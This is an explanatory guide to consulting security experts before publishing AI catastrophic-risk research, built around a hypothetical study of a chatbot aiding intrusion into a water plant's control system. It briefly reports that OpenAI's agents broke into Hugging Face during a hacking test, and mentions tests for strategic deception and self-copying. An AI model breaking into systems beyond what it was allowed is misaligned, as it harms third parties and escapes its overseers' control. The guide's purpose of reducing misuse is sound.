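# Consulting security experts before publishing sensitive research on AI and catastrophic risk

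## What pre-publication security consultation is and why authors use it

Pre-publication security consultation means showing a draft to specialists in computer, biological, chemical, nuclear or national security before publication and asking them to identify errors and anything that could help someone do harm. The author requests the review and makes the final decisions about the text. Researchers who study AI and catastrophic risk especially need this advice because they often know much more about AI models than about the attacks those models might assist.

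In a hypothetical case, four machine-learning researchers test whether a chatbot helps people break into the control system of a simulated water plant. Volunteers with the chatbot finish in two thirds of the time taken by those without it. The team writes a paper that includes the most effective prompts, and ends it by forecasting that within two years criminal gangs will be able to carry out attacks on water supplies that only states can carry out today.

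This draft might help attackers, because the prompts and the notes on where volunteers got stuck could save a real intruder some weeks. It may also be wrong, because the simulation may leave out the step that takes real intruders longest. If so, nobody on the team knows about that step, but an engineer from a water company would quickly notice that it was missing.

A security reviewer is a specialist who reads a draft either for content that could help someone cause harm (a hazard review) or for claims that are false, overstated or unsupported (an accuracy review). Few people can do both for the same draft. A former intelligence officer, for example, may know a great deal about what criminal gangs want but be unable to judge a sample size. The hazard reviewer of the water-plant paper needs to know what intruders already have and what they still lack. The accuracy reviewer needs to know whether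 the simulation resembles a plant, whether so few volunteers can support the figure of two thirds, and whether anything supports the two-year forecast.

The two reviews can also lead to opposite requests, since an accuracy reviewer will usually want more of the method included and a hazard reviewer may want some of it removed. If the prompts don't work, publishing them helps an intruder very little, so a draft that does well in accuracy review deserves a more careful hazard review.

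Authors consult security experts before publication, rather than leaving critics to find mistakes afterwards, mainly because some mistakes can't be repaired. A team can correct a bad forecast after publishing it, but it can't recall a set of prompts. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a literature review written for AI laboratories, that an author who withholds something can still release it later but can't reverse a release. Authors are also poorly placed to judge the hazard alone. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, notes that researchers may know their own domain thoroughly and still have little training in risk assessment.

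### Information hazards, dual use and marginal uplift

An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, for instance when a wrong forecast leads a utility to spend its security budget in the wrong place, but that is a matter for accuracy review.

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The water-plant study is an obvious example, since people defending water plants and people attacking them would want the same results. Wasil and colleagues describe AI progress in general as often dual-use, and authors can't use a label that fits so much of the field to decide which drafts to worry about.

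Marginal uplift, the help a publication gives an attacker beyond what is already available, is a more useful test of which material is sensitive. If the team's best prompts are small variations on ones anyone can find on a public forum, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the prompts look. But if the team spent several months working out which of forty approaches succeeds, the list of thirty-nine failures may help an attacker more than the prompts would.

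*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a Partnership on AI white paper on responsible publication, contains a similar idea. It advises authors to consider the "marginal capability increase" from their own contribution and to cite earlier work for risks shared across the field, because authors who discuss only the shared risks tend to write something generic. This measure compares a paper with earlier research, while the other compares an attacker's position before and after reading it. The results can differ because a modest technical advance can matter a lot to an attacker. Partnership on AI acknowledges in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a technology with known harmful applications past a tipping point into wide use. It is therefore a weak answer to tell a hazard reviewer that a contribution is only incremental.

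### What the practice borrows from peer review and from software security

In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to independent experts, who typically judge whether it is valid, new and significant. AI conferences run a similar process. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not require reviewers to read supplementary material. The security symposium of USENIX, an association of computing researchers and practitioners, does not require them to read optional appendices. Research teams tend to put their prompts, code and protocols in these sections, and those are most of what a hazard reviewer would ask for first. Reviewers also seldom repeat the experiments.

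Peer review also comes late. NeurIPS, USENIX and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, all allow authors to post a preprint during review, so a paper may have been public for months before a reviewer raises a concern. Under ICML's 2026 rules, the organisers also publish the originally submitted version of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final one. If an author cuts a hazardous passage at a reviewer's request, it still appears in the submitted version. For such a venue, hazard review has to happen before submission.

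In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed date. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, a 2025 paper on reaching affected parties at scale, describes this as a long-accepted best practice that has mostly worked but becomes difficult when many parties are involved. The case for it, set out in USENIX's 2025 ethics guidelines, is that publishing before a fix exposes the software's users, but so does keeping quiet, because an adversary may find the same flaw independently. A vendor's confirmation of a bug doesn't test an author's wider claims, such as a two-year forecast.

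It also assumes that someone is responsible for fixing the flaw. Partnership on AI gives the example of a method for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can patch. An author could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but would have to work out who really does that work, and the search might reveal that the method exists.

Security consultation takes the independent expert reader, the duty of confidentiality and the habit of declaring conflicts of interest from peer review. It takes two practices from coordinated disclosure: sharing findings privately before publishing them, and the embargo, an agreed period during which those who have seen a finding do not make it public. The Paraphrase Project, a biosecurity study whose authors worked with DNA-synthesis companies before publication, drew on both traditions. Because consultation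 has no editor, the author picks the readers and may ignore their advice. This makes it a weaker guarantee of independence than peer review and a poor substitute for it.

### Advice, clearance and contractual review

A consulted specialist gives advice that the author may reject. This distinguishes consultation from two other practices in which someone reads a draft before publication.

Clearance is permission from a body with the authority to refuse it. According to Partnership on AI, only US government officials with the training and legal authority may decide whether to release classified information, and they may release all of it, part of it, a redacted version or none of it. Favorable comments from a retired general are therefore not clearance. A serving official's informal approval counts only if deciding is that official's job and the author has followed the proper procedure.

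A developer's right to review a text comes from a contract. Suppose the water-plant team had early access to an unreleased model and in return promised to show the developer any manuscript thirty days before publication. Depending on the contract's wording, the developer might have the right only to comment, to remove its own confidential information, or to delay publication for a time. The developer also has its own interests, so it may object strongly to an embarrassing result and ignore a hazardous one that concerns another company's product.

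In practice, the three can arrive in one email. A developer's security staff might suggest dropping a paragraph because it would help attackers, then require the author to remove a figure under the access agreement. The author can dispute the suggestion freely but has to check the contract before disputing the requirement. The distinction also matters to readers, who will take "security experts reviewed this paper" to mean independent advice unless the author says otherwise.

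### How AI research came to the question

Computer scientists were already arguing in 2018 about whether to withhold results. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said authors should publish potentially harmful work along with a discussion of technologies or policies that could limit the harm. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought that in rare cases authors shouldn't publish at all. Scharre said the case for suppression is better when a finding is hard to discover and easy to reproduce, a test that still works well in hazard review.

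In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. Citing the danger of misuse, it initially released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, the day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI staged the release to leave time between models to analyse risks and benefits.

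Four outside institutions did some of that analysis, and OpenAI gave them both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at whether software could detect the output. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model. This is recognisably security consultation, since chosen specialists studied separate questions under a legal agreement for sharing the model before OpenAI made its final decision on release. It differs from consultation before publishing a paper because the partners were examining a model, and the paper describing GPT-2 had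 been public from the start.

It is hard to say whether the caution was necessary. With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This is equally consistent with the danger being small, the delay helping, or misuse going unnoticed. The delay had limits in any case, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare. The finding that has aged best is probably a more modest one, that OpenAI found it difficult even to discuss unreleased work with other organisations because it was unclear whom to approach or what the process should be.

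Partnership on AI, which had worked with OpenAI on publication norms since 2019, tried to supply some process. Its white paper of May 2021 made six recommendations:

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project, and should commend people who identify harmful ones.
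- Conferences and journals should add engagement with consequences to their review criteria, and should set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

The last pair usefully separates two tasks. An ordinary reviewer would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about consequences, and somebody else would decide whether the risk was a reason to hold the paper back. It was less clear who that would be. Partnership on AI listed access to suitable experts among the outstanding challenges, and elsewhere floated a standing pool of advisers, including security experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements. Wasil and colleagues later proposed that AI laboratories set up review boards for catastrophic risk, staffed from their safety and security teams, and keep sensitive findings in private time-stamped repositories.

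### Where the rules stand in 2026

None of the three conferences discussed here makes consultation with an outside security specialist a condition of submission. What they do require varies.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist and follow a code of ethics. Under the code, authors who expose a vulnerability in a system should follow the owner's disclosure procedures. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, but the ethics reviewers only comment, and the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round held mainly when the program committee raises a concern. A hazard that the ordinary reviewers miss will therefore probably never reach a specialist.

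ICML handles flagged papers the same way. It requires an impact statement, but authors may use a stock sentence saying that no consequence of the work needs highlighting. ICML's *Research Ethics*, adapted from the NeurIPS code, has no rule of its own on disclosing vulnerabilities, and it does not require authors to cover every risk from speculative uses of general-purpose methods. That exemption is sensible for a paper on a faster training algorithm, but it is less helpful for catastrophic misuse, because such misuse tends to look speculative until someone demonstrates it.

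USENIX has gone furthest on disclosure, though it recently relaxed its written requirements. For the August 2026 symposium, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) made an ethics appendix compulsory and told authors to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they found them. Authors risked rejection if they had not done so before submitting and had no convincing ethical argument for waiting. It also reminded researchers and reviewers that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. The preliminary call for 2027, whose first deadline passed in August 2026, strongly encourages the appendix but does not require it. It does not restate the disclosure rule, but it refers authors to the 2026 guidelines and the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, so it would be unwise to treat the change as permission to skip disclosure.

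Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, approval from an institutional review board, the committee that protects human research subjects, is not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand computer security research. The water-plant team could have collected proper consent forms from its volunteers and still have had no hazard review.

Laboratories have been less open about their rules than conferences have. Partnership on AI observed in 2021 that companies rarely published details of their internal reviews. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. An author can't learn from either remark what a given laboratory requires in 2026, so anyone who works for a laboratory or uses its unreleased models has to ask for the current policy and read the contract.

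## Deciding whether a draft needs security review

Authors usually have to decide for themselves whether a security specialist should read their draft, because there is no conference rule to follow. They can do this in an afternoon by listing what the draft claims and contains, asking five questions about each item, and marking the item for a hazard reviewer, an accuracy reviewer, both or neither. If every item is marked "neither", the draft can go ahead without security review.

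Many drafts don't need the list. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, an Oxford position paper (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026), proposes a screening question that takes authors a few minutes. A paper needs closer attention if it reports any test of whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks on its own, copies itself or deceives strategically. This applies whatever the result, so authors can't skip the process because they found nothing alarming. For security review, it makes sense to widen the question slightly to cover any test of whether AI helps an attacker, and any forecast of such attacks. Otherwise, a strict reader might exclude the water-plant study because the chatbot it tested advised human intruders and attacked nothing on its own.

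### Making a claim inventory

For papers that pass the screen, Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory. Each entry lists a claim, its scope, the material needed to check it, how openly the authors can share that material, and what remains uncertain. They proposed the inventory to make safety claims checkable, but it can be adapted to look for hazards because the material needed to check a claim (prompts, code, scoring rules, access to a particular model version) is often what an attacker would want.

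In the scope statement, researchers record which version of the system they tested, in what environment, with which components switched on, and what might differ in real use. For the water-plant study, the team would have to write down that the plant was simulated and that nobody had checked the simulation against a working plant. They would also have to record whether the chatbot's safeguards were active and whether volunteers also had a search engine.

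Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the inventory with an invented paper that makes three claims. The first is that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private test prompts, the second is its score on a public benchmark, and the third is that ninety days of monitoring found no sign of escalating incidents. They allow the monitoring result only as background, because nobody outside could check it. The benchmark entry mistakenly says a refusal rate was reduced "from 71% to 94%", although that is an increase. Putting each claim in a single sentence makes such mistakes easier to spot, though this one was apparently missed.

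A hazard inventory must also include material other than claims, such as appendices, code, screenshots and records of failed attempts. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory may take several hours. An author can keep it to an afternoon by starting with the abstract, the conclusion and any policy recommendations, which usually contain the claims that people will act on. The author can then go through the supplementary files, leaving out ordinary background. Assessing a dozen items at ten minutes each takes two hours.

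### Five questions for each item

1. Who could misuse this?
2. What do those people lack now?
3. What would they gain from the draft?
4. How soon would others find it anyway?
5. Could defenders do anything with it?

The first three questions need to be answered together. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that a publication helps an attacker only if the attacker can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves, a middle range of ability that the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". A foreign intelligence service may already know everything in the water-plant draft, and a teenager probably can't use it. The team should worry more about a criminal group with good programmers and no experience of industrial equipment.

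The groups that benefit most from a release depend on what is released. A scientific insight is most useful to capable groups that fell just short of it. Code helps weaker groups more, because a strong group could write its own from the paper, and a trained model helps groups that couldn't afford to train one. The answers for a paper may therefore not hold for its code repository, so the two need separate entries in the inventory.

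Authors often answer the second question by saying that the information is already public. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected several arguments against this excuse in a summary of writing on information hazards. Few people may know a fact that is publicly available, and specialists tend to overestimate how widely others know what they know. Most criminals aren't masterminds and may never make a connection that an expert finds obvious, but they can learn it from a paper. An author who cites prior publication as a reason not to worry should be able to name the source and say what the draft adds by collecting, testing or explaining the information.

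The fourth question is the easiest to abuse. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing does less harm if attackers would soon discover the finding themselves, but they don't accept the argument that another research team will soon publish it. Every team could reason that way, and the finding would come out even if all of them thought it shouldn't. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make. One objection is that a single author can't decide for the whole field, and holding back achieves little if a rival's preprint is due next week. A rule quoted in Nonlinear's summary seems a reasonable compromise: don't disclose first unless you know that disclosure is imminent, not just possible. Even then, imminent publication elsewhere is a reason to get advice quickly, because defenders are short of time too.

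If the authors can't say who might misuse an item or what those people lack, they should mark it for a hazard reviewer, whose job is to find out. The separate test for accuracy is whether a specialist outside the team's field could know that the item is wrong. Contested claims, which competent specialists are known or likely to reject, go to an accuracy reviewer automatically.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

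Most of the argument for openness depends on the fifth question. Publication can alert defenders or give them something to work with. Shevlane and Dafoe say its success depends on whether defenders already knew about the finding, whether they can understand and use it, and how many more people will start working on a solution. A solution also has to exist and be easy enough to spread.

Nearly all of these factors favour publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to act. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe found that researchers who released text-generating models after GPT-2 used the same argument for publishing. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that studying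 the attack would help people prepare defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that conclusions about software flaws may not hold for AI research. AI imitates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, and no company can patch that habit or the eyesight that fake video exploits. Other fields have the same difficulty. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of abandoning master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against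 nuclear weapons, for example by building a bunker.

Publication sometimes prompts a defence, and not only in software. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that biological research on a disease may be worth publishing if an effective treatment could follow within a reasonable time. The evidence from Grover is mixed. A detector built on the model could identify its articles, but when the team first filtered the articles with the detector, those that got through were harder to identify unless the detector had trained on many of them. These cases are consistent with the framework, which predicts that publication helps defenders when a good remedy exists and spreads easily.

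A better objection is that AI misuse isn't always social. When researchers find a way around the safeguards of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can update it for every user at once, so the software argument applies almost in full. The argument fails for a model that people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen security "in a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned their way to this without counting cases, and they left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security. Their list of factors, applied item by item, will be more useful to an author than a verdict on the whole field.

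### Twelve items from one draft

The water-plant team's inventory might look like this, with every item described only in general terms.

| Item in the draft | Reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Volunteers with the chatbot finished in two thirds of the time | Accuracy | The figure depends on a small sample and a realistic task |
| 2. The simulation behaves like a real plant | Accuracy | Only someone who has run a plant would know |
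| 3. The most effective prompts, word for word | Hazard | An intruder could use them unchanged |
| 4. The thirty-nine approaches that failed | Hazard | The list could save an intruder months |
| 5. Where volunteers got stuck, and how they got past it | Both | It helps an intruder only if real plants are similar, which an engineer can judge |
| 6. A class of request that the chatbot's safeguards miss | Hazard | The team can verify it, but it stays open until the developer acts |
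| 7. Gangs will match states within two years | Accuracy | It is a contested claim outside the team's field |
| 8. Gangs lack the skill for such attacks but not the motive | Accuracy | Police or intelligence specialists may know otherwise |
| 9. Small water companies often lack a particular safeguard | Both | It may be out of date, and it points to easy targets |
| 10. A defence that stopped most volunteers | Both | It may fail in a real plant, and describing it may show how to avoid it |
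| 11. A short summary of past incidents, from official reports | Neither | The reports are public and the summary contains no methods |
| 12. The statistical test for comparing the two groups | Neither | Ordinary peer review covers it |

Authors would most easily overlook item 4, because researchers think of reporting failed attempts as a mark of thoroughness. The people who could misuse the list are the programmers without industrial experience, who couldn't otherwise tell promising approaches from dead ends. A state would probably work this out without the list, but a gang might give up first. Defenders gain very little, since a list of failures gives them nothing to fix. All five answers suggest consulting a hazard reviewer.

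Item 6 has a different answer to the last question because the developer can act on it, so the hazard reviewer will probably advise on whom to warn and when. Item 10 is an example of what Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability, meaning that people can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack, even though the item looks entirely benign. The team shouldn't assume that a recommendation is safe to print just because it was meant to help.

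An inventory lists a draft's items separately, so it can miss hazards that exist only in combination. A reader could learn from item 9 which plants are weakly protected and from item 5 how to get past the difficult steps. Either item might be acceptable without the other. After marking the items, one of the authors should reread the whole list as if planning to use it. If any combination looks worse than its parts, the hazard reviewer should see all of those parts together.

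### Scoring the risk on a matrix

Some institutions want a score as well as answers in words. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) provides a scoring method for biological research. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed. A project team rates several questions about likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and several about consequences from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"). The likelihood scale comes from a standard that US intelligence agencies use to express probability, with its seven ranges merged into five. The team averages each set of ratings, converts the averages to two final scores, and looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid, where each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

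| Risk group | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Low | No action; the research proceeds |
| Intermediate | The research proceeds, but the published results leave out hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | The research proceeds, but the results go only to selected people who need to know them |
| Critical | Nobody does the research |

In the working paper's example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so its authors would publish it without the methodology or the sensitive data. The organisation's leaders are meant to consider this grouping alongside the team's written answers and the benefits, and they can call in independent experts for difficult cases.

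Each score starts as someone's guess, even though it looks like a measurement, and averaging four guesses to get 2.75 doesn't make them any better informed. The team may have no idea how likely misuse is. Atanda and colleagues sensibly accept "I don't know" as an answer to the questions about preventing, detecting and tracing misuse, but that answer is hard to average with numerical scores.

The grid also hides large differences among small probabilities. Atanda and colleagues, drawing on a 2008 critique of risk matrices by Louis Anthony Cox, note that likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same range. If a successful attack would kill ten thousand people, the expected number of deaths is one at 0.01% and a hundred at 1%, yet both cases get the same pair of scores. Atanda and colleagues say the problem is worst for very unlikely, very severe events, where the grid can put threats of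 little concern in the intermediate group, and they advise users to judge those cases with special care.

Unfortunately, research on catastrophic risk is mostly about unlikely events with severe consequences. The list of failures in the water-plant draft would probably score 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, but so would many other items, both dangerous and harmless. Atanda and colleagues suggest calculating expected harm directly in such cases, but that requires a probability nobody has. Scoring is still useful for finding disagreement. If one author gives an item a likelihood of 1 and another gives it 3, they should find out why before averaging their scores.

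### Screening drafts with language models

Authors may want a language model to decide which drafts need security review, because it can read one in seconds. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026), probably the largest test of this idea so far, screened biology preprints for dual-use content. It used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A search for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals, along with related terms, narrowed these to 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on seventeen criteria: nine on dual-use research, three on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five, devised for the study, on excessive technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the study flagged a paper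 if its average on any criterion reached 3.

It flagged 232 of the 1,000 (23%). All 1,000 were recent papers that had already matched a keyword, so the rate is weak evidence of how common such content is on bioRxiv as a whole. Sharma and colleagues caution that a flag doesn't mean a paper is dangerous or that its authors were negligent.

The study reports no false-positive or false-negative rate because there was no large set of human judgments to compare the model's scores with. One of the two substitutes it offers is a pair of control groups of 500 papers each. Biology papers outside the keyword results averaged 0.02, and papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences averaged 0.001. These near-zero scores show that the model can distinguish virology from computer science, but an author needs it to distinguish a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one, which is harder.

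The other substitute is agreement between the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and about half the criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The lowest values were for routes to making or acquiring dangerous agents and for details relevant to weapons, which a hazard reviewer would care about more than almost anything else. Changing the model also made a large difference. On the same 1,000 papers, the average score was 1.16 from GPT-4.1 and 0.19 from gpt-oss:120b, a model that anyone can download. Without human judgments, no one can tell which was more accurate.

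Error rates from another field give a rough idea of what to expect. *CARF* (2026) tested language models on choosing articles about causes of death from their titles and abstracts. Three leading models without special training missed 10 to 13 of 166 relevant articles and wrongly included 117 to 149 others, so nearly half of their selections were wrong. Hazard screening is likely to be harder because people disagree more about the right answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges agreed closely when they checked reviews against a list of planted errors, with correlations of at least 0.90. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges had to decide without a list whether a criticism was valid.

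A model is more useful as a second reader. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends using models to challenge decisions people have already made, and reports that they caught some human mistakes that would otherwise have lost evidence. An author could likewise finish the inventory, ask a model what is missing, and look again at anything it suggests. But if the model finds nothing, the author shouldn't take any item off the hazard reviewer's list. The keyword search used by Sharma and colleagues looked for biological and chemical terms, so it would have discarded the water-plant draft at once.

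Pasting the draft into a commercial AI service takes the text out of the authors' control. Depending on the provider's terms, the company may keep it, let staff read it or train future models on it. Uploading it may also breach a confidentiality agreement with whoever supplied the data. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*, a 2026 consensus among 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals or their delegates, lists confidentiality as a concern even for ordinary manuscripts. Authors should first read the provider's terms on storage and training, and keep items already marked for hazard review out of the service unless an agreement clearly protects them. Running a downloaded model on the team's own computer avoids the problem, although the low scores from gpt-oss:120b suggest that such a model might flag much less. Submitting only the abstract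 is also safer, but the most hazardous material is usually in the appendix.

### Two kinds of mistake, and why to start early

Marking too much as hazardous takes up the time of scarce reviewers and delays work that defenders could use. Secrecy also keeps out critics who would have found errors, and Nonlinear's summary concludes that ideas protected from criticism are likely to be bad. In a survey it cites, some members of the effective altruism movement complained that certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts thought necessary. To reduce overmarking, authors can withhold or ask about single items instead of the whole draft, and write down which group they worry might misuse each one. If they can't name a group even after asking a specialist, they should probably release the item.

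The opposite mistake is to post a preprint and notice the hazard only afterwards. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 article on research during the COVID-19 pandemic, warns that preprints bypass a late opportunity for dual-use oversight. Preprint servers commonly keep earlier versions available, so uploading a corrected draft doesn't remove the hazardous passage. Authors can request a withdrawal, but they should speak to a security reviewer before explaining the reason in public, because a visible attempt to suppress something can draw attention to it. Consulting a reviewer before posting usually takes only a few weeks and avoids these problems, so authors should do it whenever they are unsure about an item.

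Asking before the study begins is easier still. The water-plant team could then choose a fictional control system that shares no weak points with a real one, decide not to record failed approaches in detail, or store the prompts apart from the rest of the data. It could also write the volunteers' consent forms and its funding agreement so that neither commits the team to releasing everything. Once the study is over, changing any of this means repeating work or breaking a promise.

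The RAND process uses two forms. The team submits the first with the project proposal. It has ten questions and takes under half an hour, and a team that answers that the project won't produce an information hazard can skip the follow-up questions. The second form has sixteen questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than the midpoint, when it knows more about what the work might reveal. It repeats both forms before publication to catch hazards that nobody expected. For life scientists who want a simpler option, Daniel Greene, who has worked for the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, recommends the Dual-Use Quickscan from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. An AI team can get most of the benefit by drafting its claim inventory from the study plan, with a guess at each result, and updating it as results come in.

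## Choosing reviewers, agreeing terms and sharing the draft

After making the inventory, authors have to find people who can answer the questions it raises. Almost everyone with the right knowledge has a stake in the subject, because people mostly learn about attacks by selling protection, building AI models or working for a government. Authors should look for reviewers whose interests differ from one another, and ask about those interests before sending anything.

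### Six kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | What they know | What they may miss | Their likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responders, who investigate break-ins | What intruders really do, and where they give up | Attacks that nobody detected or reported | Their firms often sell protection, and alarm is good for sales |
| Academic security researchers | Whether a method works and whether an experiment supports a claim | The money, patience and organisation that a real attack takes | They may have a competing paper, and many favour openness |
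| Biosecurity specialists | Which laboratory steps are difficult | How tests of AI models go wrong | They work in a small field with few funders, where a careless approval could be costly |
| AI developers' safety teams | The model, its safeguards and its record of misuse | Other companies' models, and conditions in the target industry | Their employer's reputation and trade secrets |
| Independent evaluators | How a test of a model can mislead | The target industry, and anything the developer didn't show them | They need developers' goodwill to get access |
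| Former officials | What states and criminal groups want | Changes since they left office | Consulting clients, and loyalty to their old institution |

Former officials have a further handicap. They may know that a claim is wrong but be unable to explain why without revealing classified information. (Serving officials are a separate matter, because some of them can act on what they read.)

Experts in a subject may also be poor judges of what beginners find hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology specialists tested their own scenarios on a version of the company's models that answers even harmful requests. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and a novice. This gave OpenAI opinions about realistic work that a fixed set of questions couldn't provide, but the novice scores were still guesses about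 other people's difficulties. The water-plant team has a record of where its volunteers got stuck, which is better evidence, and its reviewers should see at least a summary of it.

Independent evaluators are good at finding flaws in a test, but they can only assess what they have seen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may judge the water-plant team's statistics very well and know nothing about how the developer uses its own models.

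Five reviewers would be enough for the water-plant draft. An incident responder with experience of industrial equipment would read everything as the hazard reviewer. An engineer from a water company would check the simulation, and a former police or intelligence officer would comment on what gangs want. The chatbot developer's safety team would look at the type of request its safeguards miss. The fifth reviewer would be an academic who doubts that chatbots help intruders much.

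### Why one reviewer should doubt the thesis

The academic is on the panel because the other four reviewers might all accept the paper's main assumption. Reviewers who already believe a thesis tend to check only the details. They might debate whether gangs will need two years or four to match states, and never raise the question someone will certainly ask after publication, which is why a gang with easier ways to make money would attack a water plant at all.

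The sceptic has to have worked on the subject and be able to give reasons the authors can check. Someone who thinks all talk of AI catastrophe is silly will object to the topic whatever the draft contains, so the authors will learn nothing about their two-thirds figure. Published criticism of similar work is a good sign, especially if the critic has ever conceded a point.

Sceptics are much less useful for hazard review. Someone who believes chatbots don't help intruders will probably think the prompts are harmless for the same reason. So the academic should review the experimental design, the results and the forecast, while someone who takes the threat seriously should judge whether the prompts are dangerous.

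A sceptic may use the preview to prepare a public attack on the paper. Authors can reasonably ask the sceptic to wait until publication, but the terms shouldn't forbid criticism after that, because a critic who has read the draft carefully will at least be responding to what the paper claims.

### Terms to settle before sending anything

A page of plain terms is enough for most reviewers. The water-plant team might write to the engineer as follows.

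| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Please tell us whether the simulation leaves out any step that delays real intruders. We aren't asking you to approve the paper. |
| Confidentiality | Please don't share or discuss the draft before publication, or the sensitive parts at any time. You may use what you learn to protect your own plant. We won't reveal your name or comments without permission. |
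| Deadline | Three weeks from today. We won't treat silence as agreement. |
| Payment | A fixed fee, whatever you conclude. |
| Credit | We will name you only with your written consent, and will state which parts and which version you read. |
| Conflicts of interest | Please list any employer, client, investment or competing paper that readers would want to know about. |
| Who decides | The authors decide what to publish. |
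| Objections | We will answer them in writing. If you think an item is dangerous, we will hold it back until a second hazard reviewer has read it. You may withdraw your name at any time. |

The permission to protect the plant matters because, without it, an engineer who recognises a weakness in their own equipment has to choose between breaking a promise and leaving the weakness unfixed.

Version numbers matter because authors revise drafts after review. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published two reviews of one section of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. The original review covered the report as it stood, and the updated one covered the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR also promised a further review if the final text differed in any way that affected its opinion. A small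 team doesn't need to publish two reviews, but its acknowledgements shouldn't imply that a reviewer read a later version than the one they saw.

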